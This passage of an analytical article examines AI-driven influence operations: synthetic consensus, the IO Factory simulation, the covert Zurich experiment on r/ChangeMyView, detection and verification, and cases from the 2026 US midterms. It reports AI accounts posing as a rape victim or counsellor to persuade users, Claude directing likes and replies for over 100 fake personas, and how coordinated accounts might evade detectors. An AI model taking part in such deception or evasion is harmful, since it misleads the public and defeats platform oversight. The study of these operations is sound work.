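The same article makes firmer claims about recent history. It reports that deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. None of those cases required a swarm. It also describes pro-Kremlin websites that seem to exist mainly to feed text to AI companies' web crawlers.

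Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe how swarms might in the future harass journalists until they withdraw from public life, or spread so much doubt about courts and election officials that voters accept a postponed election. They call these pathways conditional and mention developments that could weaken them, including a return to news outlets that check what they publish.

### Synthetic consensus

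The harm most specific to swarms is synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. It works because independent agreement is usually good evidence that a claim is true. If ten neighbours who have not spoken to each other all say that a bridge is closed, it almost certainly is.

To put numbers on this, suppose a reader starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person who comments on it is right 70% of the time. If $n$ people independently say it is true, the odds become:

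$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{n}$$

One opinion brings the reader to 70% confidence, and ten independent opinions bring her to 99.98%. But if one person controls all ten accounts and knows no more than anyone else, they count as one opinion, so $n$ is 1 and she should stop at 70%. If that person would post the claim whether or not it was true, the posts are no evidence either way, and she should stay at 50%. She can't make either correction because she can't see who controls the accounts.

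The possibility of a swarm also makes honest crowds less believable, even where there is no swarm. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that one controller runs all ten accounts and would make them agree whether or not the claim is true. Ten independent people who are each right 70% of the time will all be right only about 3% of the time, whereas the controller's accounts always agree. Unanimity is therefore some evidence of a controller, and the reader's confidence in the claim should be about 56% instead of 99.98%.

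A network of accounts can also influence people without teaching them anything about the facts. A resident who sees ten posts against the port may learn little about it but conclude that opposing it is normal in her town. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence. They suggest that a swarm could plant the same story in communities that usually disagree, so that it seems to have support on all sides. The conversation experiments didn't measure this effect, since each participant talked with only one persuader.

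### A campaign inside a computer

Olejnik and colleagues built IO Factory, released in August 2026, to study whole campaigns without running one on real people. Language models play the users of a simulated platform with posts, likes, follows and feeds. Most users are "civilians". Campaign accounts look like ordinary users to the civilians but get private guidance from a manager program, which reads progress reports and never posts. A campaign passes through ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the result.

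Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for every belief under study. When a civilian comes across a post, another language model acts as a judge and rates it, and a fixed rule then changes the civilian's score by

$$\Delta = p \times \tau \times u \times r \times \lambda \times d \times \gamma$$

Here $p$ is how persuasive the judge finds the post, $\tau$ is the civilian's trust in its source, and $u$ is how readily the civilian changes. The factor $r$ shrinks if the civilian has seen the same post before, $\lambda$ is an update rate for the belief, $d$ is the direction the post pushes, and $\gamma$ is the judge's confidence. With invented values of 0.6 for $p$, 0.5 for $\tau$, 0.1 for $\lambda$, 0.8 for $\gamma$ and 1 for the rest, one post moves a civilian by 0.024 points.

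For every run with a campaign, Olejnik and colleagues made a matched run with the same civilians and rules but no campaign accounts or manager. They call the difference "lift":

$$\text{lift} = \text{change with the campaign} - \text{change without it}$$

Movement in the direction the campaign wanted counts as positive. The main results come from 13 pairs of runs for each campaign. Each run had 10,000 civilians, and the active runs also had 1,000 campaign accounts. One campaign promoted both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other attacked trust in public institutions.

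| Campaign's aim | Lift (0–10 scale) | Exposures that changed a score | Civilian posts on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% | 42.6% |

The first two aims gained almost the same lift, though civilians wrote nearly three times as much about Russia as about insects. The amount of discussion about a topic was therefore a poor measure of the campaign's effect, at least in this simulation. A larger run, with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign accounts, showed only that the software works at that size.

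All three lifts were statistically significant, meaning too large to come from random variation between runs of the simulation, but they do not estimate real-world persuasion, as Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge. The rule assumes that a relevant post from a trusted source moves beliefs, and the researchers set the rate. Doubling $\lambda$ in the example doubles the shift to 0.048. The simulation also had one campaign account for every ten civilians, and about half of the civilians had a recorded interaction with one. The same ratio in a country of 50 million adults would require five million fake accounts.

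Simulated people can also behave in ways that real people might not. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told AI agents how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post. When 2 out of 10 had shared it, the agents almost never did. When 20 out of 100 had, which is the same fraction, the agents shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that ignored this difference were wrong about how far posts spread. There is no reason to expect real people to respond to these counts in the same way.

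IO Factory is still useful for comparing campaigns under stated assumptions. It also produces records in which researchers know exactly which accounts are fake. People who design detectors rarely have such records from real platforms.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI accounts on users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, without telling them. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply leads them to reconsider, even in part, they can award its writer a "delta".

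*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unsigned draft, describes the method. Software removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of AI reply. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalised replies, they also received another model's guesses about the member's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the member's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, another model picked the winner through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it.

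Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, and replies from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The draft describes the AI as three to six times as persuasive as people and ranks the personalised version above 98% of the forum's most successful members.

The comparison between kinds of AI reply is more reliable, because the kind each post received was random. Its results agree with those of the survey experiments. Personalised and generic replies differed by well under the margin of error, so tailoring replies to guesses about who someone was helped little, if at all. Training on successful comments didn't help either.

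The comparison with people is much weaker. Human members chose which posts to answer instead of being assigned them at random, and many presumably wrote a quick remark rather than picking the best of 16 drafts. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478 (45%), because they dropped every post that had since disappeared. If members deleted posts for reasons connected with the replies, the results could be biased, and it is hard to know in which direction.

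A delta is also a poor measure of belief. It is a public courtesy on a forum that exists to reward good arguments, and nobody asked the members a month later what they thought. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, criticises the study for not controlling for bots, trolls, deleted posts or the forum's reward system. If other people's bots wrote some of the "human" comments, the 3% baseline doesn't measure human commenters alone.

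The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a less impressive count of 137 deltas for the accounts' 1,783 comments, or one for every 13. The draft uses a different measure, which counts posts and leaves out the deleted ones.

Some of the accounts also lied about who they were. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists personas including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A reply that begins with a false account of abuse may win a delta through sympathy or authority, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the strength of the argument. A real operator would use the same lies, so this flaw weakens the study's evidence about AI's reasoning more than its evidence about AI's usefulness for deception.

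The draft also reports that no member raised the concern that AI had written the comments, though members may have had suspicions and kept quiet. The researchers also checked the comments themselves. Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, quotes their plan to delete any comment that mentioned being AI-generated and discard the post. The accounts answered posts one at a time and did not try to create a false majority, so the experiment tested covert AI persuasion by individual accounts rather than by a swarm.

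Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch. The forum's members had not consented, and its rules banned AI-generated comments. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that telling people would have made the study impossible. The forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving anyone on the forum.

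According to Pursuit, the university's ethics board had approved arguments based on values, and the team switched to personalised replies without asking again. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said the project had yielded important insights at minimal risk. The researchers then decided not to publish, a university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people. The reader in the ten-account example faces the same problem, because such a discovery gives her a reason to discount what any stranger says.

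### Looking for unlikely similarity

One way to find a hidden network is to compare accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues explain that detectors generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. The accounts may post at similar times, share the same links or target the same people.

If two accounts each share one article a day, picked at random from a pool of 1,000, they will match on average on one day in a thousand, and on three given days in a row once in a billion. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation for two accounts that match on all three days.

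Real people do not choose what to share at random. Two fans of the same football club who have never met will share the same match report within minutes of each other. A detector therefore needs a baseline for how similar the activity of people with common interests normally is, and a genuine campaign can exceed that baseline within an hour. If a trade union emails 5,000 members a link and a suggested message at noon, the platform will have a burst of nearly identical posts aimed at the same minister by one o'clock. The activity alone looks like a network of fake accounts, but it comes from thousands of people who each decided to take part.

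False alarms are a serious problem for any platform that suspends accounts automatically, because real accounts vastly outnumber fake ones. Suppose a hypothetical platform has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to swarms, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real users. It will flag 9,000 fake accounts and 99,900 real ones, so about 92% of the flagged accounts will belong to real users. Even if the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of real users, it would still flag slightly more real accounts than fake ones.

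Swarms would make detection harder by varying their wording and posting times, but accounts that serve one goal must still have something in common. Olejnik and colleagues suggest checking how accounts divide up roles, how a story moves from source to source, and whether many accounts change their behavior together after a setback. In their simulation, the campaign accounts got the maximum score for coordinated posting in every run, so it provides no evidence that a swarm could hide. An operator could make the accounts act more independently, but they would then probably be worse at creating a sudden impression of agreement.

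Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. They don't expect any detector to stop every swarm, and aim instead to make operations more expensive and more likely to fail. They favour continuous monitoring with public audits. The monitoring would target behaviour, so that nobody has to rule on which opinions are true. Users could switch on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts from likely swarm accounts, although swarms could file false reports to get their opponents hidden.

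Fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, so platforms have a reason to do less about them than they could. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues therefore want laws that require platforms to act, with penalties such as removal from app stores or advertising markets. They acknowledge that a government could use such powers to punish platforms it dislikes. Giving independent researchers access to platform data may be the least dangerous of their proposals, because neither the government nor the platform would have the final say.

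### Why checking the text is not enough

Programs that check each post for machine writing may not reliably identify AI text. Olejnik and colleagues warn that style alone may no longer distinguish it from human text in many ordinary settings. Social media posts make this harder because a sentence or two contains few clues.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not reliably identify influence operations, because the wording of a post may not reveal who is behind it. The detector would flag fake accounts, but also the many people who use AI to translate a post or fix their grammar. It would miss an operation whose paid influencers put AI-drafted arguments into their own words.

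Automated checks also work less well in some languages than in others. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe a shortage of data for many African languages. The shortage hampers automated propaganda, because AI systems write less convincingly in those languages, but it also causes moderation tools to miss local hate speech and flag harmless posts. Operators can get around the weak writing by hiring local people, but small fact-checking organisations have no equally easy remedy.

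### Proof that a person is behind an account

Identity checks aim to limit how many accounts one controller can run, regardless of what the accounts post. If every account had to belong to a different verified person, one controller could no longer pose as ten neighbours. The simplest version requires an official document. A weaker version, proof of personhood, establishes only that a human holds the account and need not reveal who.

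Schroeder, Cha and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity and origin one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but they list serious drawbacks. Millions of internet users have no identity documents. Face, fingerprint and iris scans create sensitive records. Real-name rules expose dissidents and whistleblowers to the people they are hiding from, and may harm them more than they harm propagandists.

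A platform can partly protect users' anonymity by having a separate organisation confirm that each person is real and issue them a cryptographic credential. The platform can test whether the credential is valid without learning the person's name. If each person can use only one credential per platform, extra accounts become hard to get, while users stay anonymous to the platform and to each other. Users still have to trust the organisation that does the checking, and a government could pressure it.

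Verification also can't show who decides what an account posts. Criminals can hijack a verified account, which is why Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest repeating the check periodically. They also mention small subscription fees. A hypothetical fee of $1 a month would cost someone with 10,000 accounts $120,000 a year, which might deter a small group but not a state. Real people who agree to post AI-written messages would pass every check, so verification is weakest against the mixed operations that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect first.

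### Watermarks and labels

A watermark is a hidden pattern that software adds to a model's output so another program can recognise it. It can help identify text or images from companies that choose to use it. An operator who runs an open-weight model controls the software and can leave the watermark out, so a missing watermark does not show that a person wrote something. Finding a watermark shows only that AI was involved, which is also true of many honest posts.

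Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose that if authorities or platforms deploy their own AI accounts to answer a detected swarm, each message should carry a clear mark of its origin. They consider deploying such accounts perhaps the riskiest of their proposals, because a government could use the accounts to suppress dissent, and they would allow it only under independent oversight.

Visible labels tell the reader that AI wrote something or that an account is automated. They may do little to make an argument less persuasive, since Chen and colleagues' chatbot was no less persuasive when it identified itself as an AI. But labels could still reduce synthetic consensus. A resident who sees that all ten opponents of the port are automated accounts has no reason to count them as ten neighbours, even if she finds their arguments just as good.

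Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires some transparency about AI. Such requirements are easiest to enforce against companies that operate openly and have business to lose. Someone who runs fake accounts from abroad already works to hide his identity and is unlikely to obey a law that tells him to label his posts.

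## What AI-assisted influence operations have achieved so far

Operators already use AI, mostly to write posts and make pictures for accounts that people still run. The known operations published a great deal but, with a few exceptions, reached few real people. Nobody has shown that any of them changed the result of an election. But hardly anyone has measured what their audiences believed before and after, so the lack of proof is weaker evidence of no effect than it seems.

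Reports about these operations measure different things. Output is what an operation publishes, such as posts, videos and fake articles. Reach is the number of real people who see that output. Belief change is the difference it makes to what those people think, and political effect is the difference it makes to votes, turnout or policy. An operation can publish a lot and reach few people, and a video with a million views may not change any viewer's opinion. AI clearly makes output cheaper to produce, but people who study influence operations disagree about how much it changes reach, beliefs or political outcomes.

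### The baseline from 2016

The best evidence on belief change comes from an influence operation that predates AI-written propaganda. In a 2023 paper in Nature Communications, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues studied the accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter before the 2016 US presidential election. They surveyed about 1,500 Americans several times during the election campaign and matched their answers to the posts that appeared in their Twitter feeds. This let them compare people who could have seen many Russian posts with people who could have seen few or none.

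Just 1% of users received 70% of the exposure, and most of them were strong Republicans, whom the campaign had little need to persuade. Even in the last month before the vote, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

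"No detectable effect" has to be read with the size of the survey in mind. If researchers compare two groups of $n$ people each, and answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With 750 people in each group and an assumed $\sigma$ of 30, the margin is about 3 points. Surveying the same people twice, as Eady and colleagues did, narrows it. A survey of this size can rule out a large average shift but could miss a shift of half a point. The study also covers only Twitter, so it leaves out the Agency's posts on Facebook and Instagram and the Democratic Party emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked.

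### The Breakout Scale

Few investigators can link people's survey answers to what they saw in their feeds, so most rate an operation by how far it spreads. They usually use the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution.

| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| One | One platform, and no further than the community where it started |
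| Two | Either several communities on one platform, or several platforms without leaving the first community on any of them |
| Three | Several platforms, with spread to new communities on more than one |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat its claims uncritically |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

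The scale is quick to apply, and investigators can use it without data on anyone's opinions. But it records where a message spread and doesn't measure how many people saw or believed it. A single share by a senator puts an operation in Category Five even if nobody reads the post. An operation could reach Category Six without persuading any voters if a government overreacted to it.

### What AI did in the known cases

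OpenAI publishes reports on operators it has banned from ChatGPT. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of one, which OpenAI calls the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They had ChatGPT write short comments in which supposed Americans complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips, based on accurate reporting in a regional newspaper, about the prices a grid operator pays for reserve capacity. Accounts on X, most likely fake, posted the results next to links to real news stories.

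The same operators used ChatGPT for office work. They had it write code to automate logins, tidy lists of usernames for spreadsheets and polish work reports. One report explained how to keep Facebook from noticing that accounts were working together. ChatGPT refused their requests for inflammatory attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident.

The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons that criticised American trade and technology policy. Its operators specified that cartoons should show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. One of them described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood platforms with comments. OpenAI also linked the campaign to accounts on X that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data, although ChatGPT had not written those posts.

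OpenAI rated the activity Category One, and most of the posts it found had little or no visible engagement. The rating may be slightly low for the data-centre campaign, since OpenAI reports that the campaign's material appeared on several platforms, which would make it Category Two. OpenAI measured output and visible reactions but had no data on what readers thought.

A more elaborate case followed in August. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with an address in Israel. Its website claimed ties to famous scholars, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. Users in Russia had ChatGPT write posts to promote the site on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and told it to remove any sign that they were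 Russian. ChatGPT also wrote replies to real Substack users and made logos for a dozen Telegram channels.

Little of what made the institute look respectable came from AI. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. ChatGPT had written none of the site's articles. One text referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently because software had translated it from a Slavic language in which *svetofor* means traffic light.

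The institute's posts typically got few views, but the Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three because it was active on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. Using ChatGPT exposed the operators, since OpenAI discovered the institute by investigating the posts they had generated with it.

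AI had a larger role in a case that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described in *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025). A commercial operator sold "influence as a service" to clients with different political aims and ran more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote their comments and decided whether each account should like, share, answer or ignore a given post. This is closer to an AI swarm than anything in OpenAI's two reports. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral, and Anthropic thought the operator valued long-lived accounts more than sudden popularity. The interactions are evidence of some reach, but they don't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

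In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University made public documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describing a more ambitious system that gathers data on individuals, builds psychological profiles and generates messages to suit each person. The documents include profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. According to the documents, the company had worked on campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied running such operations. Company documents are good evidence of what a firm wants to build or sell, but poor evidence of how well it works. The profiles do not show that GoLaxy sent anyone in Congress a message, and the personalisation experiments described earlier give little reason to think that tailoring messages would make them much more persuasive.

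Wack, Ehrett and colleagues came closest to measuring what AI adds to an influence operation in *Generative propaganda* (PNAS Nexus, 2025). They studied DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles in September 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. American survey participants found these articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. However, participants were paid to read the articles, so the survey did not measure whether more people visited the site.

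In these cases, AI is one tool among several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that operators typically combine it with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and that one Chinese operator used models from more than one company. AI helps an operator a lot if the bottleneck was writing, but producing text faster does not fix a lack of readers.

### Foreign campaigns before the 2026 midterms

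The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the largest test of AI-assisted influence operations so far, because capable AI was cheap and several governments had reasons to use it. A Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516 ran the campaign that drew the most views. It stages videos with actors and spreads them through influencers. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) follows one such attack almost hour by hour.

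On 20 October an X account created the month before, with few followers, posted two videos containing baseless accusations against a Democratic Senate candidate. Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill of Clemson University identified as bots immediately shared the post. About twelve hours later three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts then posted it in replies to politicians and journalists. The threat intelligence company Alethea counted roughly 857,000 views for the video within 24 hours. By late the next day X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

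AI was useful in this attack mainly for disguise. Linvill says Storm-1516 typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. Steinfeld's *Russland unter Verdacht* describes two of its videos about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, in which a man poses as a former pupil. The network analysis company Graphika judged them very likely fake because of unnatural facial movements and mismatches between picture and sound. The attack reached a large audience through influencers who already had followers.

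If each of the 857,000 views came from a different American, and the viewers were spread evenly across the country, about 78,000 of them would live in Texas, which has about 9% of the US population. If the video changed the votes of 1% of those Texans, a percentage invented for this example, it would change 780 votes. Texans were probably more likely than others to see a video about their own Senate race, which would raise the number, while repeat viewers, children and people who don't vote would lower it. An effect of this size would matter only in an extremely close race.

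View counts may be fake. Matryoshka, another Russian operation, also known as Operation Overload, put out AI-made clips in which celebrities such as Robert De Niro appeared to denounce Democrats, as well as clips with the logos of real broadcasters. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* reports on Bloomberg's analysis of 130 of the operation's videos and fabricated newspaper pages from September and October. Some posts reached 200,000 views within an hour and then abruptly stopped gaining views. One clip had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts.

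Real audiences don't behave like that. Most of the accounts had only a few followers and had been inactive for years, so software probably produced the views. The operators may have hoped to push the clips up the platform's feed ranking or to impress whoever pays them. Matryoshka's total view count therefore probably overstates how many people it reached. There is stronger evidence that Storm-1516's video reached real people, because accounts with established followings shared it, but its 857,000 views may also be inflated.

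The only spread KPBS describes for the Storm-1516 video is on X, which would put the video in Category Two on the scale. That is an odd result, because it ranks the video one step below the International Burke Institute, whose posts hardly anyone read.

Other foreign campaigns did worse or had other aims. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* is an overview written after the vote. Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from their own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts, over 1,000 bots and more than 150,000 posts on X in a campaign aimed at American, Israeli and French politics, but the number of posts doesn't show how many people saw them. An Iranian campaign had published about 100 articles under invented names since July 2025, mostly on relations between Iran and the United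 States.

### One post in nine

The campaign's most quoted number came from Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells software for finding fake accounts. It examined about 274,000 posts and 168,000 accounts that discussed six races in Georgia, Kansas, Maine, Michigan and Ohio between 31 August and 19 October. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*, citing the New York Times, reports that Cyabra classed about 19,300 accounts as fake or coordinated and estimated that one post in nine was inauthentic. Cyabra also found that real users drew 99.8% of views on X.

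Together the two figures imply that the fake posts were nearly invisible. If a ninth of the posts shared 0.2% of the views and the rest shared 99.8%, the average fake post had this many views for each view of a real one:

$$\frac{0.2 \,/\, 11.1}{99.8 \,/\, 88.9} \approx 0.016$$

That is about one view for every 62. The estimate is rough because the share of posts covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, while the share of views covers only X. The estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the fake accounts to look influential.

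Averages can hide local concentrations, though. Fake accounts wrote a quarter of the replies to posts by the two candidates for governor of Georgia. Total views are a poor measure of the synthetic consensus such replies can create, because journalists and campaign staff read replies more than most people do and may pass on what they take to be public opinion.

Cyabra's estimate also doesn't measure the use of AI. The company's vice-president, Keith Noble, said real people posing as someone's neighbours run some of the fake profiles. The company didn't find out who controlled the networks or whether they changed any votes. The networks attacked candidates of both parties in four of the races, so their effects may have partly cancelled out.

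Profit can be a better explanation than propaganda for some fake political content. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports a New York Times count of at least 304 AI-made pro-Trump influencers on TikTok since January 2026. Some had more than 35,000 followers and posts with over half a million views. Each post probably cost $1 to $3 to make. TikTok called the accounts spammers seeking engagement and saw no sign of a covert operation, but the Times found clusters of accounts that used the same wording, pictures and sound effects. Trump shared content from one of the accounts, which would be enough for Category Five if they turned out to be an influence operation.

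### Political adverts made with AI

American campaigns openly spent far more on AI than any foreign operator is known to have spent secretly. Their adverts generally aren't influence operations, because the sponsors don't hide their identity, but they show what happens when well-funded advertisers put AI-made material in front of voters. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, published running totals.

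| Count | AI-made adverts found | Estimated spending | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| October | 220 | over $137 million | 27% |
| Last weekend before the vote | close to 300 | over $187 million | – |

The May figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and the September ones from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), which also explains the method. The researchers followed news reports, searched for adverts with an AI disclaimer and looked for signs of AI in the adverts they were already tracking. They used estimates by the company AdImpact for the spending on each advert. UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) gives the October count, and CNA gives the last one.

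All of these totals are probably too low, because nobody can spot every use of AI. The disclaimer column is probably too high, because adverts with a disclaimer are the easiest to find. No federal rule requires a disclaimer. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign adverts, but not all of those laws require one.

In the 2024 cycle the project had recorded about $50,000 of such spending. The increase is very large, even if closer attention to these adverts explains part of it. The figures count what sponsors paid to run the adverts on television and online, so they are closer to a measure of reach than Cyabra's count of posts.

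Over 90% of the money behind AI-generated political adverts supported Republicans, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). In Michigan, Mike Rogers released an advert showing his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, plotting inside a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians in Greek costume. Another advert showed El-Sayed laughing at cards that celebrated the September 11 attacks. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign released a video of his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon. El-Sayed and Talarico both won their elections.

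The Democratic strategist Basil Smikle told NHPR that many of the adverts were too absurd to work. They may also backfire. In a survey for the AAPC Foundation, the charitable arm of a political consultants' association, 95% of respondents found it unacceptable to make a video in which an opponent says something he never said, according to UA.News, so voters who recognise such a video as fake may hold it against the sponsor.

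None of this measures the adverts' effect. A candidate who loses by four points after running an AI-made advert might have lost by five without it, or by three. Campaigns that expect to lose may also be more willing to try something outrageous, so the adverts could be associated with defeat without causing it. New York University's Center for Technology Policy thought such adverts probably do more to raise money and mobilise supporters than to change anyone's choice of candidate. If so, any effect would appear mainly in donations and turnout. A campaign could get better evidence than election results provide by showing the AI-made advert in some randomly chosen areas and an ordinary one in the others, then surveying voters in both.

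### Assessments after the vote

Republicans lost both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms, as many polls had predicted. NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) found no widespread disruption at the polls. Within days, the New York Times reported that US officials had seen only subdued foreign meddling. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS Trump Tried to Undermine the Nation’s Elections. It Didn’t Work*, the Times article says that Russian campaigns against Democrats gained little traction and that the Kremlin may care more about the French elections in spring 2027.

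These judgments concern reach and disruption. American officials use "interference" for tampering with the machinery of voting and "influence" for attempts to sway the public, so a finding of no interference can be mistaken for a finding of no influence. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports on a classified assessment that found no successful interference but concluded that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns. The lack of successful interference is compatible with a small effect on opinion.

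Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation declined to quantify the effect of Russian operations on the US midterms. Its acting head, Anait Khoperia, told the news site Glavcom that a real estimate would have to cover reach, audience engagement and possible changes in how people voted, as well as the number of fakes (*Стало відомо, як Росія намагалася вплинути на проміжні вибори у США*). Ukraine has an interest in making Russian propaganda look dangerous, which makes this restraint more credible.

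### Why sceptics expect small effects

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay have argued that fears about AI and elections are exaggerated, first with Hugo Mercier in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) and later in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). Their argument starts from limited demand for misinformation. Even before AI could write any, the internet held far more false material than anyone could read, and a small, highly partisan minority consumed most of it. If people aren't looking for more, doubling the supply mostly adds material that nobody reads.

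Limited attention and trust further reduce the effect. A fake account competes with news outlets, celebrities and friends for the same few minutes, and most people put more trust in sources they know. More convincing fakes help less than one might expect, because crude ones already convince people who want to believe them. People vote based on party loyalty, the economy and their own lives, and a stranger's post can rarely outweigh these.

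The record fits the sceptics' argument well. The fake accounts in Cyabra's sample and the International Burke Institute published a great deal but found few readers. Storm-1516 did find an audience, through influencers whose followers already trusted them. Even Linvill, who has tracked Russian propaganda for years, told KPBS that "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever", though he added that operators can reinforce what people already believe.

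That addition is a problem for the sceptics. Alethea's founder, Lisa Kaplan, thinks the late Russian posts aimed to affect turnout by stirring up anger or fear. A fake video could enrage a supporter who had planned to stay at home and get her to vote without changing her opinions, so surveys of attitudes would miss the effect. Eady and colleagues studied voting as well as attitudes in 2016 and found no effect on either, which is some evidence against the idea, at least for one campaign on one platform.

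The demand argument is also stronger for posts than for conversations. A person who would never look for propaganda may still ask a chatbot about a candidate or answer a friendly stranger in a forum. The experiments in earlier sections found sizeable effects among people who talked to an AI. So far, the known operations have mostly used AI to make more posts, the use for which the sceptics' case is strongest.

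### What investigators may be missing

The main reply to the sceptics is that studies cover only the operations that were caught. In a hypothetical set of 100 operations, 90 are clumsy and reach nobody, and 10 are skilful and reach many people. Investigators who find 80% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the skilful ones will record 72 failures and one success. They will conclude that about 1% of operations succeed, when the true figure is 10%. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore made a version of this point to CNA after the midterms. Some attempts may come to light much later, and the people they targeted have reasons to keep quiet.

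The sceptics can answer that the more people an operation reaches, the harder it is to keep secret. A message that millions of people see also attracts researchers, journalists and the candidate's lawyers, as Storm-1516's video did within days. This is a good answer when the content itself looks suspicious, but it works less well when the operator pays a real person to express a plausible opinion. In September 2024 US prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT with secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee media company whose commentators already had large audiences. Many people had seen the company's videos, but it took a criminal investigation to expose the funding.

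AI companies' evidence is also incomplete. OpenAI can see what people do with ChatGPT, but not what an operator does with a downloaded open-weight model. It reports that a Chinese strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run on their own machines. The operators in OpenAI's reports may therefore be the careless or less well-equipped ones.

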